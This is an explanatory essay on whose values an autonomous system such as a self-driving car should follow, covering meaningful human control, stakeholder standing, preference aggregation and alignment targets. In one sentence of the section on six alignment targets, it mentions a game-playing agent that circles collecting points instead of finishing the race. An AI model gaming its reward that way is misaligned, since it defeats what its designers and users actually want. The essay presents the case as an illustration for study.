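# Whose values should an autonomous system follow? Choosing the reference group for value alignment

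## The question and the concepts it rests on

Value alignment is the match between what an automated system does and the values of some person or group. People want different things, though engineers often treat alignment as the technical problem of making a system do what people want. A self-driving car, for example, carries passengers, shares the road with pedestrians and cyclists, and operates under laws that none of them wrote. A system's reference group is the people whose values, interests or reasons its behaviour ought to match. Whoever builds or regulates the system chooses that group, sometimes without noticing.

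### A commuter, a cyclist and a double line

A passenger is riding to the office in an automated car for an important meeting. At its present speed, the car will get her there on time, in 20 minutes. Then it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. The road has solid double yellow lines down the middle, which vehicles may not cross in either direction. The opposite lane is empty at the moment, but the passenger can see no safe passing zone ahead. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put this case to 18 specialists in automated driving. The case is based on a real one. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, describe a video in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta meets a cyclist on such a road and stays behind for a long stretch.

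*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) models the three parties roughly as follows. The passenger wants to arrive on time. The cyclist wants to ride safely and fairly comfortably, with enough room when a car passes and no car close behind for long. The lawmaker wants vehicles to keep to their lanes for the safety of everyone on the road.

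The cyclist's interests may partly match the passenger's. Staying behind obeys the law and spares the cyclist a close pass, but it also leaves a car following closely. In experiments that Suryana and colleagues cite, riders felt more at risk after about 20 seconds of this. A wide, careful overtake across the double line might suit both the passenger and the cyclist, and only the lawmaker's rule would forbid it.

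Several of the 18 specialists thought the car should overtake. Only one said outright that it should stay behind, and that person was also the only one with a background in the law of automated vehicles. One dissenter is weak evidence, and the interviewers chose the 12 academics and six people from industry for their expertise, not to represent road users. Still, the pattern suggests that the answer may depend on who is asked.

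A human driver would settle the matter on the spot, and the next driver might settle it differently. But Suryana and colleagues point out that the designers of automated vehicles have to settle such trade-offs systematically, for every vehicle that runs the software. If they allow a liberty that does little harm when one driver takes it once, it becomes a policy for the whole fleet.

### The two parts of value alignment

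*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. For the car behind the cyclist, this covers detecting the rider, estimating the gap, representing the lane rule and acting on all of it every time. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, engineers ought to encode. Better cameras will not settle whether being late for a meeting is any reason to cross a painted line, because that is a normative question.

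Gabriel also distinguishes a modest version of the goal from an ambitious one. The modest version aligns a system with some plausible scheme of human values and keeps it from unsafe outcomes. The ambitious version aligns it with the correct or best scheme, for a whole society or the whole world. The modest version settles little in the cyclist case, because a car could meet it by following at a safe distance or, perhaps, by passing wide on an empty road.

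Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that engineers can solve the technical part first and load the values in later, because the methods they use to build an agent may limit the values they can give it. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. That structure suits moral theories that tell people to maximise some good better than it suits rights, which rule out certain acts however much good they would do. The double line raises the same difficulty. If an engineer enters the lane rule as a penalty, to be added up with delay and discomfort, a long enough delay will lead the vehicle to cross the line. Entering the rule as a fixed limit prevents this, however long the delay. The engineer's choice therefore largely decides how much the lawmaker's wishes count against the passenger's.

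Another way to try to avoid the normative part would be to let the system learn values from what people do. Designers could train a car on thousands of hours of human driving so that it copies how people treat cyclists. Gabriel replies that someone must still decide whose behaviour should go into the data. If most drivers in the recordings cross the double line, the car will learn to cross it, and its designers will have made drivers the reference group without deciding to. The fact that people do something also doesn't show that they ought to. Such data can still be useful, but somebody has to justify the selection on other grounds.

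### Meaningful human control

A second body of work approaches the same difficulty in terms of responsibility. Its central term, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) credits the phrase to Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 argued for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. Campaigners and some governments adopted the phrase, but nobody had a detailed account of what it required.

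The adjective matters because a human can be present and still control very little. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause the attack, but he may have no information about the target and no real alternative. If the weapon then kills civilians, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by an autonomous system for which no person can fairly answer.

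Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built the missing account out of the philosophy of free will. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two conditions:

- **Reasons-responsiveness.** The process that leads to the action can recognise strong reasons for acting or not acting, and can act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, falls short here.
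- **Ownership.** The process is the person's own. She sees that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well and still lack ownership.

Neither condition requires a will exempt from cause and effect, and on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reading, neither requires the whole process to take place inside one person's head. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, so handing a decision to a machine does not automatically end human responsibility for it. That responsibility depends on whether the whole process, including the machine, still meets suitable versions of the two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets both.

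The **tracking condition** adapts reasons-responsiveness. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it brings a test with it. Take a reason R and a behaviour B that R supports. Other things being equal, the system tracks R if two statements are true:

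1. If R held, the system would do B.
2. If R did not hold, the system would not do B.

Both statements concern what would happen under different conditions, so watching the car once is not enough to identify the reference group, since the same manoeuvre can fit several. Suppose the car stays behind the cyclist. If it would have passed on an otherwise identical road with a broken line, it was tracking the lane rule. If it would have stayed behind there too, because the rider was wobbling, it was tracking the cyclist's safety. If it would have driven the same way with a passenger who was in no hurry, her meeting was not among the reasons it tracked.

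The system must also track the facts that the reasons are about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A car that recognised cyclists by their bright jackets might do well for months and then fail to recognise the first rider in a grey coat, whatever its designers had intended. Perfect responsiveness is impossible, so somebody also has to decide how much is enough for a given use.

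The **tracing condition** adapts ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is too impaired to make responsible choices when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink.

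The most important part of the requirement is that the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No individual in that organisation has both understanding and responsibility, so a gap opens. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, find the same split in partly automated cars, where a manufacturer that knows the limits of its product can pass responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions. The framework is deliberately vague about how much understanding is enough, so that it can apply to many kinds of system.

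### What counts as the system

This literature uses "automated system" to mean much more than the car, which is its everyday meaning. For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a driving system includes the vehicle and the people in it, the whole traffic environment, and the social, legal and political institutions around them. Signs, markings and traffic rules belong to the system because they reflect the intentions of the people who designed and enacted them, so a car that responds to the double line is indirectly responding to a road authority.

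The wide definition changes what can count as a solution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a car which cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it separate lanes. On the commuter's road, a cycle path would remove the conflict without changing the software. A change in the law could have much the same effect. An expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed said that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour, and expected the car to pass for that reason.

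It also means that someone other than the driver can control the car. A legislator can share in controlling it, so long as the car responds to the purpose of the legislation. The framework can therefore be used for vehicles with no driver. But the car might then have to track more people's reasons, which creates more possible disagreements.

### Where alignment and control meet

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, treats tracking as a form of the alignment problem. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result, which is close to what Gabriel asks of an aligned agent. Kozlovski writes that a primary challenge is deciding "whose and which reasons" the system should track and what to do when those reasons conflict.

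*Human-controllable AI* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, claiming that meaningful human control does not guarantee value alignment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar claim. They imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what the commander wants, for the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly to blame. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control.

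The two positions are compatible once the reference group is named. The weapon is aligned with the commander and badly misaligned with the civilians nearby and with the law. Calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom, and saying that it "tracks the relevant reasons" is incomplete without saying whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "relevant" in two ways. They agree with critics that present weapons fail the tracking condition, partly because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. But when they discuss the rogue commander, they treat the commander's own reasons as enough. They say that their definition leaves open whose reasons count, provided that the reasons are human, and that settling this means deciding which norms and values a system should follow.

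In the cyclist case, two valid applications of the same tracking condition give different answers because they choose different reference groups. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always follow all the traffic rules society sets through its public authorities and need not defer to an individual driver's reading of them, so the car stays behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues ask their experts and arrive at a framework that puts safety first and permits limited, justified departures from the rules, so the car may cross the line.

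Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a way to order reasons by how closely they bear on a manoeuvre, but they say that which reasons a particular system should track "remains a normative question", on which reasonable people may disagree. Seven years later, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates the framework for AI agents that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf. It also notes that the original account leaves open whose reasons, and which of them, a system ought to track.

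Anyone who puts such a car on the road must therefore decide whose values its behaviour should follow, and who must both understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. Answering one question does not answer the other. A manufacturer could build a car that strictly obeys traffic law, while only its engineers know that it will stay behind a cyclist indefinitely and only the commuter accepts responsibility for the trip. The car would follow the lawmaker's reasons, but nobody would meet the tracing condition. Or the commuter could choose a setting that passes cyclists with inches to spare, knowing exactly how the car behaves and accepting the blame for it. She would meet the tracing condition, but the cyclist's safety would still have almost no influence on how the car drives.

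## Listing the groups that have a claim

A manufacturer whose car strictly obeys traffic law has chosen a reference group, and so has a commuter who sets hers to pass cyclists with inches to spare. Both have left people out, so it helps to start from a full list. For a self-driving car, the candidates are its passengers, its owner, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, the local community, the general public, lawmakers and the manufacturer. They may have a claim because the car acts on their behalf, because it puts them at risk, because they belong to the political community whose roads it uses, or because they have expertise it depends on. One person can have a claim on several of these grounds. For example, the commuter may also cycle at weekends and vote in local elections.

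### Protection and a say

Standing, a group's entitlement to have its values or interests counted, can mean a claim to protection or a claim to a say in how the system behaves. A four-year-old on the pavement has as strong a claim as anyone not to be hit by a self-driving car, but nobody thinks her opinions should decide how it drives. Tourists are in much the same position. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that states deny the vote to children and to foreigners who are passing through, yet a visitor on a crossing needs to reach the other side as much as a resident does.

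Some people have a say without needing protection. For example, a road official who never cycles on a road may still help decide where cars can overtake on it, because the official's authority comes from the job and not from a personal stake.

A self-driving car should protect cyclists because it can endanger them, but giving them a say in its software requires a further argument. The usual argument is that people know their own interests better than others do and defend them harder. For example, engineers who never ask cyclists may think that a slow, close pass is harmless. This argument doesn't work for small children, so adults have to speak for them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that leaving children out may not matter much as long as their parents are included, because parents invest heavily in their children. That seems too hopeful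 for roads, where parents also have other interests, such as getting to work on time.

### Passengers and owners

The passenger has a claim because the car acts on her behalf. Economists would call her the principal and the car her agent. A principal and an agent can run into trouble because they have different aims, or because the agent knows things that the principal can't check. A taxi driver who charges by the mile has a reason to take the long way round, and a visitor who doesn't know the city won't notice.

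*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this account to AI. On this view, an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from what the person wants, or one side has information that the other lacks. If engineers reward the commuter's car only for short journeys, it may corner so hard that she feels sick. Even if they get the objective right, she may be unable to tell, when the car pulls out, whether it has detected the van coming over the hill.

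A system usually has more than one principal, which LaCroix treats as a separate source of misalignment. LaCroix uses "shareholders" for those who build, deploy, regulate, profit from or use a system, and "stakeholders" for the people it affects. A passenger is therefore a shareholder, even without owning any stock. A system can be well aligned with one principal and badly misaligned with another, as with the rogue commander's weapon. LaCroix concludes that complete alignment, for all relevant principals at once, is an incoherent goal for a sufficiently complex system. Improving alignment in one respect can also make it worse in another. Adding cyclists to the people a car must serve makes its objective harder to specify, because engineers then have to write down how much delay to accept in exchange for giving cyclists more room.

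However, this account stretches the word "principal". In economics, a principal is someone who delegates, as the commuter delegated her journey to the car. The cyclist delegated nothing, so calling the cyclist a principal puts cyclists on the list without explaining why they belong there. The most obvious reason to include them is the risk they bear.

Delegation also gives the passenger limited authority, because she can't hand over a permission she never had. If she told a taxi driver to brush past a cyclist, her instruction would not excuse him. That the car drives on her behalf is a good reason to let her choose the destination and the temperature, but not how close it comes to other people.

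Baum makes a similar point about speed. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants gives standing only to them. They gain from travelling faster, while almost everyone else gains from a slower car that uses less energy. He cites a 2016 study by Mersky and Samaras, who found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed an automated vehicle, which is a large amount of fuel across a global fleet.

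The owner of a private car is often the passenger as well. A robotaxi usually belongs to a company that pays for the vehicle and its repairs, and the car acts on behalf of both the company and the passenger. Their wishes can conflict. The passenger may want the car to wait while she helps her father to his door, when the company would rather send it to the next customer. As the owner, the company has good grounds to complain if someone damages the car, but owning a dangerous object does not entitle anyone to put other people at risk with it.

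### Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers

People outside the car have a claim because it could hurt them. Their position seems morally different from the passenger's, because she chose to get in, gets to work in return, and could have taken the bus. The pedestrian at the kerb never agreed to the risk, gains nothing from her trip, and can avoid automated cars only by staying off the streets. A steel shell and airbags also protect the passenger. She may accept a rougher ride or a slightly higher risk for herself, but she can't accept a higher risk on the pedestrian's behalf. This is a reason to hold the car to a stricter standard for risks to people outside it than for risks to people inside.

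The contrast has exceptions. A child in the back seat hasn't agreed to anything, and an adult with no other way to reach the hospital hasn't agreed in any serious sense. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most ride in cars at other times, so one could argue that they have tacitly accepted traffic. But accepting ordinary traffic doesn't mean accepting whatever driving style a company later sends to its whole fleet, especially when the only way to refuse is to stay indoors.

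Pedestrians and cyclists need separate entries on the list because the car endangers them differently. A pedestrian usually crosses its path within a few seconds, and may be a small child or someone who cannot see. A cyclist shares the lane, sometimes for minutes, and can suffer from a car that stays behind as well as from one that passes. A car that always waits therefore suits pedestrians better than cyclists. Other drivers are also at risk, but their vehicles give them some protection and can endanger others. Much of their claim concerns delay. One of the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed about the commuter's case worried about frustrating the people stuck behind the automated car.

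If bearing any risk at all gave a person a veto, the most timid pedestrian in town could keep every car off the road. People outside a car can also endanger those inside it, as when a cyclist swerves without looking and the car has to brake. A defender of the claim can answer that it is stronger when the risk is larger and weaker when the person could easily avoid it. That seems right, but somebody then has to measure the risks and decide which are too small to count, and it doesn't follow that the people who bear the risks should do this.

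### The local community, the public and lawmakers

Neighbours have a claim that other citizens lack because, as Goodin explains, people who live close together interact more often, more deeply, over a wider range of matters and with more certainty. Making common rules is therefore more efficient for them than bargaining on every occasion. The residents of a street with a school, for example, meet the same cars every morning and know where the children run out into the road.

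But Goodin argues that nearness was only ever a stand-in for these other features, and that it has become a poor one now that people so often affect others far away. The school street may also be the main route to work for people who live ten miles away. Local habits can be dangerous, too. One specialist in Suryana and colleagues' paper held that automated cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. Goodin would still leave truly local matters to local people, and where a car should slow down for a school seems to be one.

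The general public pays for the roads, breathes the exhaust and lives under the law. But it is such a large group that the many people who never cycle could outvote cyclists on how much room to leave them. Giving more votes to those with more at stake might fix this, but Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get them. He defends one person, one vote because a parliament decides many things, and someone with little at stake in one matter has more at stake in another, so it roughly evens out. He doubts that this works for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A public vote on overtaking software would have the same problem.

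Lawmakers' claim comes from the public they represent. They can turn many conflicting demands into one rule that binds everybody, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. Their claim is weaker when the people in danger are not voters, such as children and visitors. Lawmakers also can't foresee every situation on the road, which leaves open how strictly a car should follow their rules.

### Who decides who decides

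The all-affected principle in political philosophy might cover all these groups. Under this principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, supports it with an imaginary referendum on where the United States government should hold an atmospheric nuclear test. If the test is held over Nevada, the fallout would harm only Americans. If it is held near the border, the wind would carry the fallout to Mexicans. American voters choose the border. If existing territory settles who may vote, there is nothing undemocratic about the result, even though the Mexicans it harms had no vote. A carmaker that asks only its customers how close its cars should pass cyclists likewise excludes people affected by the decision.

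Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers every interest or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually affect someone, probably affect them, or only possibly do so. Robert Goodin had taken the broadest view in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides, so nobody can use its actual effects to choose the voters in advance. Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible outcome might affect should have a vote, which would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

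*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. It also points out that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it is far from obvious that everyone should have an equal share. For the car, unequal shares would mean giving the cyclist on the road more weight than a taxpayer at home, which would bring back the problem of measuring stakes.

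A narrower alternative gives a say only to those whom a rule binds, such as the drivers and cyclists who must obey the lane markings. Arrhenius objects that this would give the people of Copenhagen no say over Swedish law on nuclear plants, which does not bind them even though they live just across the water from one. Similarly, traffic law could allow cars to mount the pavement without requiring anything of the people walking there, so they would have no say either.

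A vote cannot settle which groups belong on the list, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. This is called the boundary problem. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage in the United States and other countries, where women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, if a carmaker polled its customers on whether to poll cyclists as well, it would already have given the customers the power to keep cyclists out.

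The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve this problem. Arrhenius replies that Whelan confuses an ideal with a procedure. Nobody could assemble a new electorate for every decision, let alone each time a car overtakes. But people can still use the all-affected principle to judge existing procedures, and by that test a consultation that includes cyclists is better than one that doesn't. This answers Whelan convincingly, but it only helps a manufacturer compare lists of affected groups, not determine when a list is complete.

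The problem also becomes less pressing if firm limits protect outsiders, although someone still has to choose those limits. For example, a cyclist has less reason to demand a vote on a car's settings if no setting allows the car to come within five feet of them.

### The manufacturer

The manufacturer's claim rests on its engineers' expertise. They know how far the sensors reach in fog and how quickly the car can stop, and a policy that ignores what they know may be impossible to carry out. But knowing how to make a car leave five feet of room doesn't show that it should leave five feet rather than three. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

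The engineers' knowledge of other people is limited as well. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, thinks it highly improbable that a designer could identify all the necessary stakeholders, values and facts. He recommends building in ways for people to contest a system, so that reasons the designer missed can still change it. Manufacturers also earn their money from people who buy cars or rides, not from cyclists as such. These are good reasons to limit the manufacturer's say, but it will always have some, because somebody at the company has to set up any process that brings in the other groups.

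### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Designers who don't want to impose their own values may hope to build a machine that learns society's values and follows those. Baum argues that this can't spare them the ethical choices, because a society has no single view for the machine to find. The result depends on three decisions that designers must make before the machine starts to learn:

- **Standing:** whose values count.
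- **Measurement:** how to find out what those values are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them into one decision.

Who has standing affects what a system learns, as with the car that learns only from its occupants. Including more people does not make the choice neutral. Designers who include everyone alive today still leave out future generations, who will live with the pollution, and including those generations means that someone now alive has to guess what they would want.

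Values are hard to measure because a person's values are not always consistent. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed up, while a car that asks her how people ought to drive will save fuel. Both methods are easy to build, and each arguably reveals what she really values. Across 41 studies of how much people value the future, the yearly rate at which they discounted future gains and losses ranged from minus 6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rate.

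Aggregation can fail even when everyone's wishes are clear. Suryana and colleagues showed their specialists three manoeuvres: the car stays behind the cyclist, passes within its own lane, or passes by using the opposite lane. Suppose that the passenger wants to get by but would rather not face oncoming traffic, that the cyclist most wants room, and that the lawmaker most wants everyone to keep to their lanes:

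| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Pass within the lane | Use the opposite lane | Stay behind |
| Cyclist | Use the opposite lane | Stay behind | Pass within the lane |
| Lawmaker | Stay behind | Pass within the lane | Use the opposite lane |

Passing within the lane beats using the opposite lane by two votes to one. Using the opposite lane beats staying behind, also by two to one. But staying behind beats passing within the lane by the same margin, so every option loses to another. If the three parties vote on two manoeuvres and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides what the car does.

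This is Condorcet's paradox. One way to avoid it is to count how strongly each party feels, but that requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade off against anything else. For example, one person may think nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain level, while another may think nobody should ever restrict how people drive.

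Designers can make these choices without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that work on value alignment often combines people's values only implicitly or indirectly. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth.)

Seth Baum concludes that the case for following society's values is weaker than it looks, and that the case for building in a chosen ethical view is correspondingly stronger. The second claim is less secure, because anyone who builds in a chosen view must also decide whether it covers cyclists, children and future generations, as Baum acknowledges. The choice of whom to consult also isn't arbitrary just because it isn't neutral. Asking cyclists about cars that pass them closely is a contestable decision, but a better one than asking only people in cars.

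### How 18 specialists drew up the list

Suryana and colleagues listed the groups by first collecting reasons and then asking whose they were. They invited 35 specialists in automated driving, found through their professional networks and then referrals, and interviewed the 18 who agreed. They asked what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then split the answers into separate statements and noted the behaviour each one recommended, the reason for it and the group that reason belonged to.

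They sorted the reasons into 13 categories. Six are social: compliance with regulations, social legitimacy, fairness, adaptation to local norms, interaction with people, and public acceptance. Four concern the trip and its effects: safety, efficiency, comfort, and the environment. The last three are continuous control of the vehicle, handing control back to a driver, and keeping the driver or system ready.

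The researchers tied each category to one or more groups. For example, they tied efficiency and comfort partly to the occupants, emissions to the general public and designers, and legal compliance to lawmakers, road users and designers. Distant groups such as lawmakers and the public mostly supplied broad moral reasons, while people near the car supplied reasons about particular manoeuvres. Designers appeared at every level. Owners are not listed separately, perhaps because the specialists pictured a private car with its owner inside.

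The specialists were describing what the other groups would want, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. For example, three specialists argued that a car following too closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable or stressed, and treated this as a reason to overtake. Cyclists may well agree, but the researchers recruited none of the 18 specialists as passengers or cyclists. The 13 categories are therefore good evidence of what a thoughtful designer should consider, but much weaker evidence of what each group wants.

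The same caution applies to the specialists' advice on the commuter's road. The researchers asked what would happen next, and some specialists also said what *should* happen. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited its programming and safety. Five expected a human to take the controls and pass, which would leave the decision to the person in the car instead of the lawmaker. Those who thought the car should overtake argued that waiting disrupts traffic, which can raise risk and emissions, annoy the passenger and reduce public support for automated cars. They accepted that passing might break the law.

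Suryana and colleagues drew on these answers for a framework that puts safety first and allows limited departures from the law. Under it, a car that can fully maintain safety should favour practical action where strict obedience would reduce comfort or efficiency, or harm the environment. The researchers inferred these priorities from how the specialists talked. They also asked the specialists directly to rank the intentions of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but left those answers for a later publication.

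Even a clear ranking might not have settled whether to overtake. One specialist cited safety as a reason to stay behind, because overtaking is risky, while another cited it as a reason to pass, because holding up traffic also creates risks.

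## Deciding what to track: wishes, interests or good reasons

Once cyclists are on the list, an engineer still has to decide how the car should take them into account. It could follow what cyclists ask for, what they usually do, what is good for them, or what there is good reason to do when one of them is on the road. These can differ even for a single person, so it helps to start with the commuter alone.

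### Six things a car could follow

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose the commuter tells the car to reach the office as fast as possible.

A car that followed her *instructions* to the letter would run every red light. Gabriel warns of this danger with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. Software can fail in the same way. Engineers trained an artificial agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it circled collecting points without ever finishing the race.

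Her *intention* is to arrive before nine without a crash or a fine. The car must understand language and custom fairly well to work that out, because she never mentioned red lights. But intentions can be mistaken or malicious. She may be hurrying because she misread her calendar, or she may want to scare a cyclist who shouted at her yesterday.

Her *revealed preferences* are the ones her behaviour shows, such as a habit of driving ten miles an hour over the limit. Gabriel points out that many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. She may love speed, hate being late, or never check the speedometer. Her past driving also includes few emergencies, where her preferences may matter most. And people adapt to what they have. A cyclist who has always ridden among aggressive drivers may no longer expect more than a foot of room, and a car that learned from his expectations would leave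 him only that much.

Her *informed preferences* are what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. If she doesn't know that her meeting has moved to ten, her informed preference is not to hurry. Following informed preferences corrects for ignorance but not malice, since a person can know exactly how much a close pass frightens a cyclist and enjoy it for that reason.

Her *interests* are what is objectively good for her, such as health, security and friendships. If she has slept for three hours, a slow, smooth ride might be better for her than a fast one. People agree more about the basics of well-being than about most moral questions, which makes interests an attractive target. But it may be in her interest for the car to push in at every junction, and that doesn't entitle the car to do so.

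The last target is *values*, meaning what the car morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. The commuter may believe that nobody should frighten a cyclist to save five minutes, although she has done it herself. Gabriel favours this target because moral principles can combine the other targets. A principle might tell the car to follow her directions unless that would harm someone else. He accepts, though, that engineers can only align a system with people's beliefs about value, not with value itself. They still have to decide whose beliefs to use, and who has the right to make that decision.

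### Wishes and good reasons

Work on meaningful human control has a similar ambiguity, because "reason" can mean two things. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone.

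Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That is her motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. She could also know that it will rain but fail to see that as a reason to take one. The commuter can make the same two kinds of mistake. She may think the cyclist is waving her past when he is signalling a turn, or she may see him wobble and not treat that as a reason to leave more room.

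Most earlier writers described tracking in terms of motivation. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons from proximal ones, such as the intention to steer right, to distal ones, such as the plan to get home safely. Veluwenkamp keeps this scale but proposes placing facts on it instead of intentions and plans, because people can be mistaken in both.

The argument for this begins with the theories of responsibility on which the framework rests. They excuse people who can't respond to reasons, such as a drug addict with irresistible cravings. But the addict responds well to her motivating reasons. She wants the high, believes the drug will provide it, and takes the drug. She can't respond to the good reasons to stop, such as a better life and more friends. The theories must therefore be about normative reasons. Since meaningful human control is plausible largely because of these theories, Veluwenkamp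 concludes that the tracking condition must be about normative reasons too.

The last step seems to hold even though the addict's own responsibility is in question and the car's is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and it's hard to see why that part should meet a lower standard than the rest. There is also a moral case for the conclusion. If the commuter mistakes the cyclist's signal for a wave, a car that tracks her wishes perfectly will pull out just as he turns across its path.

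Kozlovski objects that ignoring people's motives can also be wrong. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One proposal in the literature is to set moral boundaries on what a vehicle considers, so that it never judges a passenger's choice of destination.

Veluwenkamp's view may be able to account for this case. An adult's choice of destination could itself be a reason to take him there, even when the choice is foolish. His choice would be a much weaker reason if he told the car to drive over a neighbour's flower bed. A wish would then matter only to the extent that there is good reason to respect it. Somebody still has to decide how much a wish should count, and the child who loses the college fund might decide differently.

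### Whether good reasons make the reference group unnecessary

If a car should respond to facts, it may seem that nobody has to choose whose values it follows. Its stopping distance doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and two feet doesn't become enough room for a cyclist because nine out of ten drivers think it is. On this view, a poll is at best evidence about what the car has good reason to do.

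It can still be good evidence, because many of the relevant facts are about people. For example, close passes frighten cyclists, and the obvious way to find out how much is to ask cyclists, not drivers. So a designer who accepts Veluwenkamp's view still has to choose whom to consult, but will choose the people most likely to know. This works less well for deciding how to weigh fright against delay, since no group is clearly expert on that. Gabriel's point about value applies here too, because engineers can only build in somebody's beliefs about what the good reasons are.

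Veluwenkamp also argues that the framework, as its defenders present it, needs reasons that belong to particular people, which raises the question again more directly. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it depends on who has it, and agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. A man who drives to see his mother because she is *his* mother has an agent-relative reason. If he goes only because the visit will create a certain amount of happiness, his reason is agent-neutral, and he would have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger if that would create as much happiness.

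The argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.

If these claims are all true, the framework is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. One such theory is classical utilitarianism, which holds that everyone has a moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. On this view, if a wet road gives a car's operator a reason to want the car to slow down, it gives the designer the same reason. Knowing that the car responded to the wet road therefore doesn't show whether the operator or the designer controlled it. Many other forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, have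 the same difficulty.

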